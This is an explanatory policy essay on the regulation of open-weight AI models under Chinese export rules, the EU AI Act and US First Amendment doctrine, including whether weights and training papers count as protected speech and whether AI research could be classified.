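It isn't clear that posting weights would count as an export. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists what triggers the duty to register, such as selling or licensing a technology abroad or giving a foreigner control of it. An open-weight licence lets foreigners use the model, so it might qualify as licensing abroad, but the ministries may have had commercial deals in mind. The duty to register took effect at once, while the proposed controls were open for comment until 15 November.

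If China required approval for its best open releases, people who want to restrict American ones would have a stronger case, because there would be fewer Chinese substitutes.

### Open models under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market. It exempts developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, such as technical documentation for regulators, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

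A developer loses this exemption if its model poses what the Act calls a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk if training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold of 2025. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties are the same for developers of open and closed models.

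Kimi K3 probably exceeds the European threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. Engineers usually estimate training compute at six operations per active weight per token of text. With 104 billion active weights, K3 would reach the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot AI hasn't disclosed how much text it used, but DeepSeek trained the much smaller V3 on nearly 15 trillion tokens.

The duties work best before release. Protecting a model from thieves is pointless once anyone can download it, and a developer can't reliably monitor incidents on other people's computers. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, which would affect European companies that host it but wouldn't remove copies already on private machines. Still, the Act gives an open developer a legal reason to test a model while it can still decide not to publish it. These duties don't apply to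 a paper that only describes how to train a model, because the paper isn't itself a model.

### Are weights speech?

An American law like the EU's would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software in general is speech, let alone whether model weights are. In the encryption cases, judges protected source code because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another.

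Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that weights don't qualify as speech, because people use them to make a computer do something, not to communicate with each other. He printed the code for a toy model next to some of its weights. Someone with a little programming knowledge can follow the code, but even an expert can't read the numbers. He also rejects the argument that weights are speech because people can learn about a model by running it. He thinks that reasoning would make speech of padlocks and bank robberies too, and he quotes the legal scholar Orin Kerr's observation that the best way to learn how a padlock works is to take one apart, and that robbing a bank is the most instructive lesson in bank robbery.

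Mark and Scher reach the same conclusion and compare weights with object code. They think the First Amendment probably does protect the algorithms for training and running a model, which engineers write, read and discuss.

The lawyer Michel Paradis takes almost the opposite view. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), he argues that a language model's weights are data representing an enormous collection of speech. Developers choose what goes into that collection, much as an editor chooses the contents of an anthology. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media, the Supreme Court treated compiling other people's speech as expressive, even when a company does it by algorithm. Paradis also thinks it doesn't matter that nobody can read weights directly, since nobody can read the raw data of a digital photograph either.

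The photograph is a weak comparison. Decoding it reproduces the picture the photographer took, whereas a model produces text that its developer never saw and might disagree with. The argument about editing is better, especially for a model trained to express a point of view, such as Paradis's example of one trained only on Fox News transcripts. But a rule about models that can break into computer networks has little to do with anyone's editorial choices.

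Users may also have First Amendment rights. Rozenshtein accepts that a law that stopped people from using a model might violate those rights, just as a ban on selling video games would, even though a game's object code isn't speech. But he argues that most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. That argument looks weaker since June 2026, when a single letter led Anthropic to withdraw two hosted models from all its customers.

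Courts also protect the right to receive speech. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Someone who wanted to download a banned Chinese model could make a similar argument, at least about the text it produces. Mark and Scher think text a person creates with a model is probably protected as that person's own speech.

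### What the government would have to prove

Even if weights are speech, the government can sometimes restrict them. The table sets out the main tests.

| Test | When it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate scrutiny | A rule aims at what software does, or at how people distribute it | The rule substantially serves an important interest |
| Strict scrutiny | A rule aims at what speech is about | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
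| Safeguards for licensing | People need permission before they speak | Clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, with the burden on the government |
| Classic prior restraint | The government forbids a publication in advance | The publication will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage |

Judges have often upheld limits on software based on what it does. Mark and Scher cite rulings on programs that defeat copy protection and on files for making guns. A limit on weights might survive for the same reason, but the outcome could depend on which test regulators use. A court may treat a threshold based on computing power as neutral because it ignores a model's output, but it is a crude measure of danger. Asking a model how to culture a pathogen is a more relevant test, but it depends on the content of the answer, so it may bring strict scrutiny. Paradis would apply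 strict scrutiny to both tests.

Mark and Scher think the government could pass even that test. They rely on a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let it forbid a charity from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups. The Court accepted that any help might free up resources for violence, and didn't require proof of an imminent attack. The precedent supports their argument less than they suggest, because the law in that case covered help given to named groups. A developer who posts weights gives them to everyone, and few of those people plan violence.

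They also think licensing would need a new law, because courts expect Congress to clearly authorize decisions of such importance. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, since it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible advice even if courts decide that they aren't, because a company in Anthropic's position would still want a published standard for approval, which the June letter lacked.

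### Why a recipe is better protected than a weights file

The American government would find it much harder to suppress a paper describing a training recipe than to suppress the weights, even though the weights are more useful to a lone criminal. In First Amendment cases, courts first ask whether people are communicating ideas, and only then consider the danger. A training paper uses sentences, equations and results to communicate with other researchers, and courts protect that kind of speech most readily. A computer can run a weights file without anyone understanding it, which makes the file directly usable but is also the main reason to doubt that it is speech.

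This legal approach works fairly well against lone criminals but badly against a rival state with plenty of chips, because the information that may help such a state most is also what the law protects most.

Training code falls between the paper and the weights, because people can read it and a computer can run it. Paradis argues that algorithms get less protection than weights, because courts let governments restrict some instructions, such as those for making illegal drugs. But besides giving instructions, a paper usually explains why a method works, reports what failed and compares the results with other people's.

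### Could the government classify AI research?

Mark and Scher consider a system modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, in which agencies could classify AI research, even from private laboratories or universities. (Scher works at MIRI, which keeps its research private by default.) Classified research would also lose the export exclusion, which covers only unclassified information.

They accept that using such a system to stop publication would be a classic prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The standard comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, when the government tried to stop newspapers from printing a history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers even though the history was classified. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he couldn't say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

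If an American laboratory had written DeepSeek's paper on R1, this standard would have been hard to meet. The damage would have been irreparable in one sense, since nobody could make readers forget the method. But it wouldn't have been direct, because a reader would have needed a strong base model, chips and a successful training run, and somebody would then have had to misuse the result. It wouldn't have been immediate, because all this takes months. It would also have been far from certain, since most groups that used the paper built models for solving mathematics problems.

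A judge might well stop publication of a paper that described a simple way to make an already public model design a contagious virus. Readers could try the method the same day, though they would still need a laboratory to make the virus. Blocking that one paper wouldn't justify classifying a whole field in advance.

In the Progressive case, a judge did find the standard met for an article about the hydrogen bomb, but everyone knew what such a bomb could do. Mark and Scher conceded in 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The government has somewhat more evidence now, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have broken into other organizations' systems. But those were closed models undergoing tests, so the break-ins are weak evidence of the danger of a published paper.

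Classifying research doesn't stop a determined publisher either. The government would have to go to court, where a trial might reveal more of the secret and everyone would learn which paper to look for. Secrecy is much easier to enforce against employees and contractors who agreed to it in return for access.

The largest American laboratories already keep most of their training recipes secret, so classification would mainly stop universities and nonprofits, such as the Allen Institute for AI, from publishing theirs. Mark and Scher think courts protect academic research more strongly than commercial research, so the government would have its weakest case against the groups it most needed to restrict.
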